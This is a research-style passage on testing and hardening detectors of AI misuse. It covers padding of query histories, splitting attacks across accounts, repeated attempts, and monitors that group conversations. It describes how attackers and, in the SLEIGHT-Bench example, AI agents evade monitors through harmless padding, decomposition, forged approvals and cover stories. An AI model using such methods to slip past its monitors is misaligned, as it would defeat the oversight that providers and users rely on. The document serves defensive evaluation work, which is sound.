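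Detectors that run while a user is active also need correct labels for unfinished histories. Suppose an attacker asks five recipe questions before making the first harmful request. Labelling the history harmful before that request would train the detector to flag innocent users who ask about recipes.

### How much adversarial data to add

Too much adversarial training makes a detector flag nearly everything. When rewrites had a weight of 10%, the agent on AgentDyn completed no tasks, presumably because the detector deleted text the agent needed. Only 1.2% of attacks succeeded, but an agent this impaired would carry out few of an attacker's instructions anyway.

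The effect of smaller weights on the agent's usefulness is harder to measure. In the table, a weight of 1% appears to have reduced completed tasks on AgentDyn by more than ten percentage points. However, the 36.7% average for the detector without adversarial training is unstable. It fell to 18.3% when the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, and to 23.3% when they raised it to 0.75. The detector deletes fewer sentences at a higher threshold, so raising it should not have made the agent so much less useful, and chance probably explains a good part of the difference. Chance is much less likely to explain the drop on rewrites from about 26% at a weight of 1% to 3% at a weight of 5%.

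The loss of usefulness also depended on the kind of task. In banking and on the messaging service Slack, adversarial training made attacks much less successful with little or no loss of usefulness. On GitHub, where programmers share code, it made the agent much less useful and gave little extra protection. The researchers therefore recommend choosing α on data from the intended use. They also note that an instruction within a useful sentence can't be removed without losing the whole sentence, and that all of their tests were in English.

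Montaruli and colleagues trained detectors on varying shares of their disguised packages. Their simulated attacker searched for combinations of changes that lowered the detector's score. It could add useless code over several rounds, because the amount needed to fool the detector was not known in advance. Adding useless code is the closest equivalent here to padding a history with extra queries.

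On a standard collection of packages, with a false-positive rate of 1%, adversarial training raised detection of disguised packages from 24.3% to 86.8%. The new rate is about 3.6 times the old one, which the paper describes as an increase of 2.5 times. The researchers created new disguises against the retrained detector, so it had not simply memorised the training examples. But they used the same types of change as in training, so the result doesn't show how well the detector works against attackers with other methods. Detection of undisguised malicious packages stayed at about 95%.

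They then ran the detector on 122,398 package releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days, of which 354 were known to be malicious. Here the benefit of adversarial training nearly disappeared. Without it, the detector found 242 malicious packages at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 20% of the disguised packages in the training data, it found 246, gaining six that used some form of disguise and losing two that used none. With every other share, the detector did worse than without adversarial training. It found between 220 and 239 with the other shares from 10% to 90%, and only 146 with all the disguised packages.

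The lead of four packages is weak evidence that adversarial training helps, because the researchers chose 20% using these same releases. In a more convincing later test over another 37 days, the adversarially trained detector found 153 of 216 malicious packages, compared with 147 for the detector without adversarial training. After the researchers added the releases from the 80 days to both detectors' training data, the detectors found 180 and 167 respectively, with almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers counted malicious packages using public databases and their own checks of flagged packages, so the totals exclude any that nobody noticed.

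Real attackers made little use of the disguises the detector had trained against. Only 66 of the 254 malicious packages that either version of the detector found in the 80 days showed any of them. Detection fell from about 95% on the standard collection to 69% on live releases, a far larger effect than that of adversarial training. For a detector of query histories, this is a reason to work on realistic training data before building a cleverer simulated attacker.

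The 20% figure is a poor guide for other developers. Montaruli and colleagues kept the disguised packages that the detector already scored as most suspicious, whereas the loop described above adds the histories that the detector missed.

### Setting the threshold again

Retraining changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer gives the same false-positive rate. Suppose detection rises from 70% to 90% after a round of training, while the share of harmless users above the old threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%. The detector may be no better at telling attackers from other users, and lowering the old detector's threshold might have had the same effect. To check, developers have to reset the threshold on harmless histories kept out of training and compare both versions at the same false-positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports detection this way because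 a service can tolerate stopping or reviewing only a small part of its harmless traffic.

Padded attacks should not influence the threshold, because the false-positive rate would then depend on a guess about the attacker's budget.

Khilar distinguishes thresholds that a provider could have set using data from past weeks from "oracle" thresholds, which are set using harmless traffic from the very weeks under test. An oracle threshold shows how well a detector ranks attackers above other users, but no provider could have known it in advance. Khilar also tests each week with and without the simulated attack, and counts a detection only if the alarm sounds with the attack but not without it. Otherwise, a detector with many false alarms would get credit for catching attacks by luck.

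The acceptable false-positive rate depends on who handles the alarms. In the 37-day test by Montaruli and colleagues, the final detector found 92 of the 216 malicious packages at a rate of 0.1%, with 81 false alarms. At 1% it found 180, with 781 false alarms, and at 10% it found 196, with 9,152. The volunteers and staff who maintain PyPI have about 20 minutes a week for such checks, so only the lowest rate would suit them. A company that checks only the packages it uses would have far fewer to examine, so it could accept the highest. At one large company, the 10% setting gave 46 false alarms in 37 days.

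### Deciding when to stop

After each round, developers can attack the retrained detector again to decide whether another round is worthwhile. One reasonable rule is to stop once new attacks with the same k get through at a rate the developers can accept, or earlier if the detector starts to catch fewer unpadded attacks. If developers stop too soon, a new search will find many histories that the final detector misses, but too many rounds will make the detector overfit to the simulated attacker's habits.

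*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes five rounds in which researchers designed evasions aimed at the current detector's weaknesses, then retrained the detector on the results. They also gave it new measurements of physical effects, chosen because an attacker could not suppress those effects without giving up the hidden AI training. More examples may not help if the detector's inputs don't contain the evidence it needs, so when several rounds bring no improvement, developers may have to change the inputs.

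### A monitor hardened by people

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built for misuse spread over many accounts took a different route. It reads each request together with the conversation so far. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows written instructions to score the conversation for suspicion from 0 to 1. An encoder turns the same text into a list of numbers, e, and the monitor compares it with the centre c_j of each existing group of conversations:

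$$j^{*}=\arg\max_{j}\,\langle e,c_j\rangle.$$

The monitor adds the conversation to the most similar group, j*, or starts a new group if even that similarity is below a threshold. For each group, it keeps a list of the most suspicious conversations, regardless of which accounts they came from.

A request gets a closer review if the current conversation is suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright, or if the highest scores in the group add up to more than a threshold and enough of them are individually high. The language model then reads the most suspicious conversations together and allows or refuses the request. About 99% of requests pass with almost no extra delay.

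Brown and colleagues built this monitor from existing models and tuned its thresholds on held-out data, without adversarially training any part of it. They also set no cap on extra queries, so their results don't show how a detector performs when attackers exceed the budget it was trained against. The instructions for the closer review mention that attackers may mix in harmless distractions, but the experiments vary the amount of harmless traffic from other users, not the number of distractions. The monitor may cope well with distractions in separate conversations, since harmless conversations should not displace suspicious ones from a group's list, but the paper does not test this.

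The researchers tested the monitor with an attack that split hacking exercises among several accounts and disguised the parts as ordinary engineering. Splitting and disguising the exercises lowered the attack's success rate only from 40% to 37% on ten hard exercises. The researchers mixed these attacks into records of ordinary coding and web tasks, and compared the monitor with one that used the same language model but read one conversation at a time.

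| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Many accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Many accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Many accounts, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | One conversation, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

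Reading across accounts helped at both levels of traffic, but catching 85% of campaigns would still mean refusing 43,000 of every million harmless conversations. A campaign counts as caught even if the monitor refuses only one late harmful request, so the researchers also measured how many harmful steps attackers took before the first refusal. Near the slow end of the range, this number fell from 37.2 with the single-conversation monitor to 25.4 with the new one. Part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns, because missed campaigns count at their full length. At the setting used for this comparison, the single-conversation monitor caught 68.3% of campaigns and the new one caught 85.0%.

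Six human testers replaced the simulated attacker and made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions. They could see the monitor's suspicion scores and groups while they worked. Changes of wording had scattered attacks across groups, so the researchers made the monitor check a set of related groups instead of one. The testers also found that ambiguous conversations stayed in a group's memory too long and caused false alarms. To fix this, the researchers removed duplicates and showed the language model only the most suspicious conversations.

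The monitor caught 82% of 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model with forged approvals, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. These sessions came from the same exercise that guided the redesign, so they don't show how the monitor would perform against new attackers. Brown and colleagues also don't report how much each change improved detection.

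Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor does not solve the problem. An attacker who works very hard at disguise, or who has strong jailbreaks, can still hide evidence and finish part of a task. The method depends on the pieces of an attack being similar enough to be grouped together, and its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. They expect it to work best where a provider can filter the traffic first, so that harmful conversations make up a larger share of what remains. That filter would have to keep the innocent-looking pieces of a divided attack.

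## Testing the detector beyond its training budget

Suppose developers train a detector against attackers who can add at most five extra queries, and it catches only 22% of attackers who can add at most fifty. They can't tell from this result whether training with fifty extra queries would have helped. To find out, they need to train several versions of the detector, each with a different budget, and test every version against attackers with several budgets.

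### The table of training and test budgets

The results form a table with a row for each training budget and a column for each test budget. Each cell holds a true-positive rate, and every cell uses the same false-positive rate. The figures here are invented and assume a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a task that needs ten queries.

| Extra queries in training | Test: none | Test: up to 5 | Test: up to 20 | Test: up to 50 | Test: up to 200 |
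|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 60% | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| Up to 5 | 91% | 88% | 55% | 22% | 6% |
| Up to 20 | 89% | 87% | 84% | 60% | 20% |
| Up to 50 | 84% | 83% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Developers who trained a detector with five extra queries and tested it only with five would report 88% detection. Against attackers who use fifty, that detector catches 22%, while one trained with fifty catches 80%. If the detector trained with fifty had also caught about 22%, more training of the same kind would be pointless. But the larger training budget lowers detection of attackers who add no queries from 91% to 84%.

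Developers have to search for new attacks against each version of the detector. Histories that fooled the version trained with five extra queries may not fool the one trained with fifty, and reusing them would make the second version look better than it is. The number of accounts and attempts should stay the same throughout the table, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a fall in detection came from the extra queries.

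A limited search found no study that fills in such a table for detectors that read query histories, although one may exist. The studies below cover part of one row or concern other kinds of detector, so they are only indirect evidence.

One of them has a useful way to summarise a row. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) tests AI judges that read the evidence for a suspected security flaw. The attacker may write a limited share of that evidence, and tries to make the judge confirm a flaw that it would otherwise reject. The researchers count only cases that the judge got right before the attack, so the attacker gets no credit for the judge's existing mistakes. For padded histories, the equivalent measure is

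$$F(b)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{h\in N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } h'\in A_b(h)\text{ escapes the detector}\big],$$

where N is the set of attacks that the detector catches without extra queries, and A_b(h) contains every version of history h with at most b of them. F(b) is the share of those attacks that b extra queries can hide.

The study summarizes the curve by its average height over the tested range and by a breakpoint, the smallest tested budget at which F has made at least half of its total rise. The breakpoint depends on where testing stops. In the second row of the invented table, F rises from 0 to 93% and the breakpoint is 50, but if the developers had stopped testing at 20, F would have risen only to 40% and the breakpoint would be 20. A measure based on a fixed level, such as the smallest budget that hides half of the attacks, is easier to compare between detectors. In this example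 that budget is 50, and developers who stopped at 20 would have to report that they never reached it.

### Making the cells comparable

Padding makes histories longer, and a long history can set off a detector even if it contains no misuse. Suppose a detector flags an account if any one query scores above a threshold, and each harmless query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. A ten-query attack with 5, 50 or 200 extra queries produces a history of 15, 60 or 210 queries. The detector would flag 0.15%, 0.6% and 2.1% of harmless histories of those lengths, respectively. If the developers set the threshold on short histories only, some of their apparent success against heavily padded attacks would come from the detector's tendency to flag heavy users.

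They therefore need harmless histories as long as the padded attacks in each column to check the false-positive rate at every length. If the rate varies, they can set a separate threshold for each length. They also need many of these histories, because a detector that flags none of 1,000 could still have a true false-positive rate of 0.3%, three times the target in the table.

Small samples cause large errors in practice. In one test, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* used 58 harmless conversations to set the thresholds of several monitors for a 10% false-positive rate. On 525 other harmless conversations, the actual rates ranged from 1.3% to 13.0%. Most of the main monitors run on the Gemma 4 model could not reach a 2% target, because they gave too many harmless conversations the highest possible score.

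Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results leads to larger overestimates of how well a defence works. Sun and colleagues compared defences that a provider could have set up in advance with the best defence picked in hindsight. When the defences could wrongly refuse up to 10% of harmless requests resembling the attacks, 68% of attacks succeeded against the best defence set up in advance and 32% against the one picked in hindsight. The gap was wider for families of attack that were new to the defences. On these families, raising the limit on wrong refusals from 0.25% to 10% cut the attack success rate by 72 percentage points for defences picked in hindsight, but by only one point for those set up in advance, and thresholds set in advance gave refusal rates far from their targets.

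The attackers in every cell also have to complete their task. In one of the benchmark's experiments, an attacker rewrote malicious instructions that a monitor had caught, and 8 of 40 rewrites got past it. Only 5 of those 8 still contained the harmful instruction. Evading detection can also reduce an attack's gains without eliminating them. In Khilar's chat-log study, the campaign that was hardest to detect gained 79% less than an undisguised one. It makes sense to report two numbers for each cell, the share of attacks flagged and the share that succeeded without being flagged. These may not add up to 100%, because some unflagged attacks fail.

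The timing of a flag also matters, because the benchmark gives a monitor credit only if its first flag comes between the agent's first harmful action and the completion of the task. On decomposed tasks, the Gemma monitors that could keep to a false-positive rate of 10% flagged 78–96% of harmful conversations. The first flag fell in the right interval in only 6–50% of them, and almost all the others came too early. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing message, so most early flags had a sensible cause. A flag raised during padding before the attack has no such cause, so it is a false alarm even though the user is an attacker.

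### The latest queries or the most suspicious ones

The covert-misuse benchmark from Brown and colleagues comes closest to testing longer obfuscation in query histories. The researchers simulated users who each sent 10 to 400 queries. A harmless user sends only pieces of biology and cybersecurity questions that AI models normally answer. Each query from an attacker has a fixed chance of being a piece of a question that models refuse, and lowering this chance has the same effect as adding padding. The harmless queries cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, so they are harder to discount than recipes or travel questions would be.

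The first detector reads only a user's most recent queries, fewer than 100, because the classifier's input length is limited. It worked well when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful, but failed when the attacker mixed in so many harmless queries that the harmful ones were no longer among those it read.

The second detector gives a language model a list of each user's 30 most suspicious queries, however old they are. A harmless query can displace a harmful one only if it looks more suspicious.

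Keeping the most suspicious queries improved detection, but padding still raised false positives considerably for every classifier the researchers tried. They report precision-recall curves (recall is another name for the true-positive rate) rather than detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate for each amount of padding, so the results can't go straight into a table of budgets. If they could, they would belong in the first row, because the researchers trained their classifier on single prompts, without padded histories.

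A rough calculation shows why padding weakens the list, though less than it weakens the window. The fine-tuned classifier that scored the queries had an AUC of 0.76 on single prompts. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, this means the average harmful prompt scores one standard deviation above the average harmless one. Suppose an attack needs 20 harmful prompts and the attacker spreads the harmless ones evenly among them.

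| Harmless prompts added | Harmful share | Harmful prompts among the latest 30 | Harmful prompts among the 30 most suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/2 | 15 | 18 |
| 60 | 1/4 | 7.5 | 13 |
| 180 | 1/10 | 3 | 9 |
| 380 | 1/20 | 1.5 | 6 |

As the history grows from 40 queries to 400, the window loses nine-tenths of its evidence and the list loses two-thirds. If the attacker sends 30 harmless prompts after the last harmful one, the window loses all of it. With 380 harmless prompts in the history, the remaining 24 places on the list go to harmless prompts that look suspicious. An ordinary user with 400 queries has a list made up entirely of such prompts, and they look more suspicious than those on the list of a user with 40 queries because they were picked from a larger set. The language model has to tell the attacker's list from that of the ordinary user with 400 queries, which is another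 reason to test with harmless histories as long as the attacker's.

Attackers can also use more queries on the task itself. When Brown and colleagues split harmful questions into more pieces, the attacks produced more correct answers, and the pieces looked more like harmless prompts. Developers should therefore run a separate test that varies the number of these queries.

### Harmless requests inside a conversation

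In 2025, Chen and colleagues designed a monitor for harmful tasks that a user splits across several requests in one conversation. It reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and stops the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes versions of this monitor that use the original instructions. For that paper, researchers took 582 harmful conversations of 3 to 13 requests each and inserted a harmless request into each gap between requests with a probability of one half.

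At a false-positive rate of 10%, the true-positive rate fell by one to five percentage points for the monitors that ran on Gemma 4, and by two to five points for those that ran on a second model, Qwen3.6. These losses are small, but the padding was also light, adding about three harmless requests to a typical conversation of seven. The researchers didn't pad the harmless conversations, so the test doesn't show whether the false-positive rate would stay at 10% if those were longer too.

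This kind of monitor's success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Chen and colleagues gave full credit for a flag on the first request. When the benchmark's researchers ran the simplest version on Gemma 4, with a threshold set in advance, its first flag came before any harmful action in 91% of harmful conversations and in the right interval in 3%. Under Chen and colleagues' measure, nearly all of these flags would count as successes.

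*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested padding against ReDiR, a defence that works inside an AI agent. Before each action, ReDiR compresses the conversation so far into eight lists of numbers and gives them to the agent's model along with the conversation. The researchers trained the compressor to produce lists that make the model stop if the conversation is leading to harm. On 365 harmful multi-turn tasks, ReDiR reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 62.2% to 5.5% for an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B.

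The researchers then took 30 harmful tasks and inserted up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Harmless requests added | All 30 tasks | 10 tasks with files | 20 tasks with terminals or databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 30% | 0% |
| 8 | 6.7% | 20% | 0% |

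Dai and colleagues conclude that padding does not systematically weaken the defence, and the overall figures give this limited support. However, eight requests is a very short range, and a defence that withstands eight may still fail at fifty. With 30 tasks, each one changes the overall success rate by 3.3 points, and two successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 21%. On the tasks with files, no attack succeeded without padding, but two or three succeeded with it. This could be chance, or it could be a real weakness that does not show up in the overall rate because the two attacks that had succeeded on the other tasks failed when the researchers added padding.

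ReDiR refused none of 50 harmless tasks, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%. The researchers did not repeat this check with longer harmless conversations. They also padded every task of a given kind with the same eight requests in the same order. An attacker who chose the padding to mislead the defence might do better with the same number of requests.

The choice of padding made a large difference in a test on malware. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) padded malicious programs to get them past MalConv, a classifier that reads a program's raw bytes. With random or harmless bytes, at most 1% of the programs evaded detection. When the attacker had full access to the classifier and chose bytes to mislead it, 2.6% evaded detection with one kilobyte of padding and 16.8% with ten. A developer who had tested only random padding would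 have concluded that padding hardly matters. The test used files instead of query histories, but testing with random harmless queries could be misleading in the same way.

### Counting repeated attempts

Persistent attackers can also try again without hiding any better. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

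$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With p = 5%, twenty attempts succeed at least once 64% of the time.

The formula assumes that every target is equally easy to beat. Suppose that half the targets can never be beaten and that each attempt on the other half has a 10% chance of success. The average on the first attempt is still 5%, but after twenty attempts the attacker has beaten only 44% of the targets, and can never beat more than 50%. Whenever targets differ in difficulty, putting the average p into the formula overstates the attacker's success, because the attacker tends to beat the easy targets first and is left with the hard ones. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the formula understates its success. The last column of the next table illustrates learning with a chance of success that starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt.

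| Attempts | Every target at 5% | Half at 10%, half unbeatable | Attacker who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 30% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 96% |
| 50 | 92% | just under 50% | over 99% |

These cases look the same in a test with one attempt per target, and the first two still look almost the same after five attempts. To distinguish them, developers have to run repeated attempts and record how many targets the attacker has beaten after each one.

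Canale did this with language models that review security alerts. In a simulated company network, other software raises the alerts, and the language model closes those it classifies as harmless so human analysts have fewer to read. The attacker writes a cover story into text it controls, such as the stated reason for an action. The attacker learns only whether the model closed the alert, then tries another story. In the table, the counts of attacks hidden by a cover story are calculated from the study's percentages, and the last row applies the formula to the first-attempt rate.

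| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without a cover story | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining attacks | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% (6) | 17% (4) |
| Closed by the last attempt | 56% (15), within eight | 17% (4), within four |
| Prediction for independent attempts | 87% | 52% |

Both models did better than the formula predicts, which suggests that some attacks were much harder to disguise than others. With so few attacks, the first-attempt rates are too close to show a difference between the models. The 56% and 17% figures are not directly comparable, because one attacker had eight attempts and the other had four.

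The results don't rule out that persistence works against Gemini 4. After the first attempt, 20 attacks remained, and three more attempts on each all failed, making 60 failures. If every attempt had a 5% chance of success, 60 failures would still occur about 5% of the time, so the data are barely compatible with that rate. At that rate, twenty more attempts on each remaining attack would hide 64% of them.

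Analysts can still see an attack when one of its alerts is closed. Canale later put Gemini 4 at the end of a complete detection system and let the attacker make four attempts on each of seven attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but both attacks had set off other alerts that the attacker could not influence, so analysts would still have seen all seven attacks. Counting closed alerts as missed attacks would have given the attacker two successes instead of none.

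### Live attackers and stored records

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes another test of repeated attempts, in which the attacker edits stored records of harmful conversations. The researchers took 40 decomposed tasks and 40 prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) that each monitor had flagged. A language model had up to five attempts to rewrite each record so that the monitor no longer flagged it. After each failure, the model was told which message had caused the flag and the monitor's reason.

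On decomposed tasks, the attacker could change only the agent's descriptions of its actions. On prompt injections, the attacker could also reword the malicious instruction. One monitor judged the purpose of the whole conversation, and the other the agent's latest action in the context of that conversation.

| Monitor and threshold | Prompt injections hidden | Decomposed tasks hidden |
|---|---|---|
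| Whole conversation, threshold of 5 out of 10 | 5 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Latest action, threshold of 5 out of 10 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Latest action, threshold for 10% false positives | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

No attacker gained anything after the second attempt, so the curve is much flatter than the one for flash-lite, even though this attacker received more information after each failure. The extra information was probably of little use because the agent's harmful actions remained in the record, and changing the text around them doesn't hide them from a monitor that judges actions. The zero for prompt injections is less informative than it looks. The threshold for 10% false positives was 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1, so the attacker had to get almost every message down to the lowest possible score.

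Stored records are good for comparing monitors because every monitor starts from the same conversations, and the researchers can easily repeat the test whenever they change a prompt or a threshold. But someone misusing a real service can drop a request that leads to a flag and look for another way to do the task. The benchmark's researchers therefore describe their result as evidence about a constrained attack, not an estimate of how often a live attacker would succeed.

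Attackers who can choose their own actions have done far better. SLEIGHT-Bench, which the benchmark's researchers cite, contains 40 attacks in which an AI agent designs its actions to suit its cover story. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of them in all ten trials. The agent itself is the adversary in those attacks, whereas a person misusing a service has to get a model to cooperate. A live misuser's evasion rate is therefore probably between 5 in 40 and 20 in 40, and neither study can narrow that range.

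Canale's design is closer to a live attack, because the attacker sees real verdicts and its attempts change what the model reads. The design can show how success grows over the first eight attempts, at least for cover stories in one simulated network, but not what happens after that or what an attacker would achieve by changing the attack itself.

A test of persistence should continue for much longer than four or five attempts. If every attempt has the same chance of success, it takes about 300 failures to rule out a chance of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Five failures on each of 20 targets make only 100, which rules out a chance of about 3% or more. At 3% per attempt, an attacker who makes fifty attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

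### Attack types left out of training

Canale also measured detection of new types of attack, which no budget in the table covers. The simulation contains 26 types, ten of which Canale wrote only after tuning the detection rules on the other sixteen. The newer attacks did not need to be more persistent or better disguised to evade the complete system, which found 14 of 81 of them (17%), compared with 113 of 128 attacks of the older types (88%).

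Further training can make this weakness worse. Canale trained a small language model on only the older types of attack to review alerts. It wrongly closed 11% of attack alerts for those types and 36% for newer types. After a further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, six versions of the model wrongly closed 14–34% of attack alerts for older types and 43–86% for newer types. They also closed more false alarms, 94–99% compared with 89% before, so the extra training had in effect raised the threshold for calling something an attack. Canale did not compare the versions at the same false-positive rate, so it is unclear how much of the change came from a worse ability to recognise new attacks and how much from a greater readiness to close alerts of any kind.

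## Finding out why detection falls

In the table of invented results for different training and test budgets, a detector trained with five extra queries caught 88% of attackers who added at most five queries, but only 22% of those who added up to fifty. Any of four faults could cause such a drop, and training with more extra queries doesn't fix all of them. This section's table gives a test for each fault.

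| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless queries dilute the evidence | Lengthen the attack with harmless queries, then to the same length with more task queries | Detection falls only with the harmless queries, and about equally whatever their source |
| The detector learned marks of the training attacker instead of the harmful purpose | Score the padding without the task queries, then pad the attack from a new source | The detector flags the padding alone, or misses attacks with new padding of the same length |
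| The training data covered too few of the possible attacks | Retrain on a wider range of tasks and disguises, with the same budget and number of examples | Detection rises even on attack families still missing from the training data |
| The threshold no longer fits, because longer harmless histories score differently | Reset it on harmless histories as long as the attacks | Detection at the intended false-positive rate differs greatly from detection at the old threshold |

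Resetting the threshold requires no training, so it makes sense to try that first and retrain last. Several causes can act together, so finding one that accounts for part of the fall in detection doesn't rule out the others.

### How padding dilutes the evidence

Suppose an attack needs ten queries, and a classifier gives every query a score. Task queries score 2 on average and harmless ones 0. All scores are independent and normally distributed around these averages, with a standard deviation of 1. The detector flags a history if its average score is higher than those of 99% of harmless histories of the same length.

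With e extra queries, the history contains N = 10 + e queries. The ten task queries contribute 20 to the total on average and the extra ones contribute nothing, so the expected average is 20/N. Averaging N independent scores reduces the standard deviation to 1/√N. Harmless histories have an expected average of 0 and the same standard deviation, which puts the threshold at 2.33/√N. In standard deviations, the attack's expected average therefore lies above the threshold by

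$$\frac{20/N-2.33/\sqrt N}{1/\sqrt N}=\frac{20}{\sqrt N}-2.33.$$

The detection rate is Φ(20/√N − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

| Extra queries | N | 20/√N | Minus 2.33 | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 4.47 | 2.14 | 98% |
| 90 | 100 | 2.00 | −0.33 | 37% |
| 390 | 400 | 1.00 | −1.33 | 9% |

The average score varies less at random over a longer history, which helps the detector, but the attack's effect on that average shrinks faster. Making the history four times as long halves 20/√N, so the classifier would have to double the gap between the scores of task queries and harmless ones to compensate. Training on more padded examples won't help a detector that can only average, unless it also improves the scores of individual queries.

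Another remedy is to change how the detector combines the scores. It could look only at the highest score in the history, or at the fifth-highest, which amounts to asking whether at least five queries look very suspicious. With the same assumptions and a false-positive rate of 1% at every length, the three rules compare as follows:

| Extra queries | Average | Fifth-highest score | Highest score |
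|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 65% |
| 90 | 37% | 65% | 36% |
| 390 | 9% | 28% | 19% |

A low-scoring harmless query pulls down the average but doesn't change the fifth-highest score. As with the list of each user's 30 most suspicious queries, longer histories contain more harmless queries that look suspicious, so the threshold has to rise, but it rises slowly, from 1.48 for 20 queries to 2.23 for 100 and 2.73 for 400. Even then, 23% of task queries score above 2.73, compared with 0.3% of harmless ones. However, keeping only one score ignores most of the evidence and catches only 65% of lightly padded attacks.

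Detectors that read text also benefit from preserving high scores instead of averaging them with many low ones. Kramár and colleagues designed a version of their cyberattack detector that uses the highest score of any token (a word or part of a word) instead of a weighted average, to stop long harmless passages from diluting a short harmful one. They also tried a compromise from earlier work that averages the scores within every stretch of a fixed length and keeps the highest average. In a query history, an attacker could weaken that compromise by spreading out the task queries so that each stretch contains few of them.

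*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares two detectors of false statements in AI answers, one that averages values from across the answer and one that keeps the highest values. The second had a higher AUC in all six cases, but its lead did not always grow with answer length. When one model's average answer length rose from 237 to 922 tokens, the lead grew from 0.081 to 0.121. For a larger model, it grew from 0.028 to 0.046. For a smaller model, whose answers only doubled in length, it fell from 0.013 to 0.010.

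The dilution test in the first table follows an experiment in *LongGuard* (2026) on six guardrails, which are models that check text for unsafe content. The researchers put an unsafe passage into inputs of 250 to 32,000 tokens and measured the passage's share of the model's attention, which is the weight the model gives each part of the text. When harmless text filled the rest of the input, that share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the rest, the share was higher in the longest inputs than in the shortest, so length alone was not the problem. However, the copies added evidence as well as length. Developers can better separate these two effects in a query history by also keeping the proportion of harmful queries fixed, for example by comparing a history of ten task queries and ten extra queries with a history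 of a hundred of each.

### A threshold from shorter histories

The calculation above resets the threshold for every length. Suppose the developers instead set it once, using harmless histories of 20 queries, which gives the averaging detector a threshold of 0.52. Averages vary less in longer histories, so at 100 queries only about one harmless history in ten million exceeds 0.52, but the detector catches only 0.07% of attacks with 90 extra queries. Resetting the threshold raises detection to 37%. Dilution causes the rest of the fall from 98%, and no threshold with a 1% false-positive rate can undo it.

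A detector that uses the highest score has the opposite problem. Its threshold for 20-query histories is 3.29. If the developers keep that threshold for 400-query histories, the detector catches 71% of attacks, more than the 65% it catches with light padding, but it also flags 18% of harmless histories. If they raise the threshold so that it flags only 1% of harmless histories, it catches 19% of attacks. Keeping the old threshold would therefore hide most of the fall in detection.

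Real detectors can drift in this direction too. Kramár and colleagues found that one of their earlier designs, which used a weighted average, raised too many false alarms on long inputs. The detector itself set the weights, so the design did not behave like the simple average in the example. Developers therefore can't predict the direction of drift from the design alone.

### Marks of the training attacker

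Training against a simple attacker can teach a model the wrong thing. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, trained image classifiers against attackers that could change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The simplest training attacker made the whole change in one step. The model trained against it correctly classified 99.1% of the images this attacker altered, but only 55.2% of unaltered images. Its accuracy was 0% against an attacker that took seven smaller steps within the same limit.

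The model had learned to infer the correct answer from how the image was altered. When the researchers made the one-step attacker start from a random point, this shortcut mostly disappeared. Accuracy was then 89.8% on unaltered images, 55.8% against the one-step attacker and 46.4% against the seven-step one. If a model is more accurate on altered inputs than on unaltered ones, it has probably learned to recognise the alteration.

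*Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) describes the general problem as overfitting to the attack used in training. Its training attacker had no fixed limit on the size of its changes but was penalized for larger ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, average accuracy against attacks not used in training was 5.9% higher than with the best comparable methods, so making the training attacker less uniform helped to some extent.

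A detector of padded histories could learn similar shortcuts. If the simulated attacker takes all its harmless queries from one collection of recipes, the detector may learn to recognise the collection. It would then catch nearly every padded attack in training but miss real attackers who pad with questions about travel. Scoring the recipe queries without the task queries would reveal the problem. Those histories contain no misuse, so the detector should flag them no more often than other harmless histories of the same length. In the second half of the test, the new padding should have the same number of queries as the old, in the same positions, so that only the source changes.

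### Training data that covers too little

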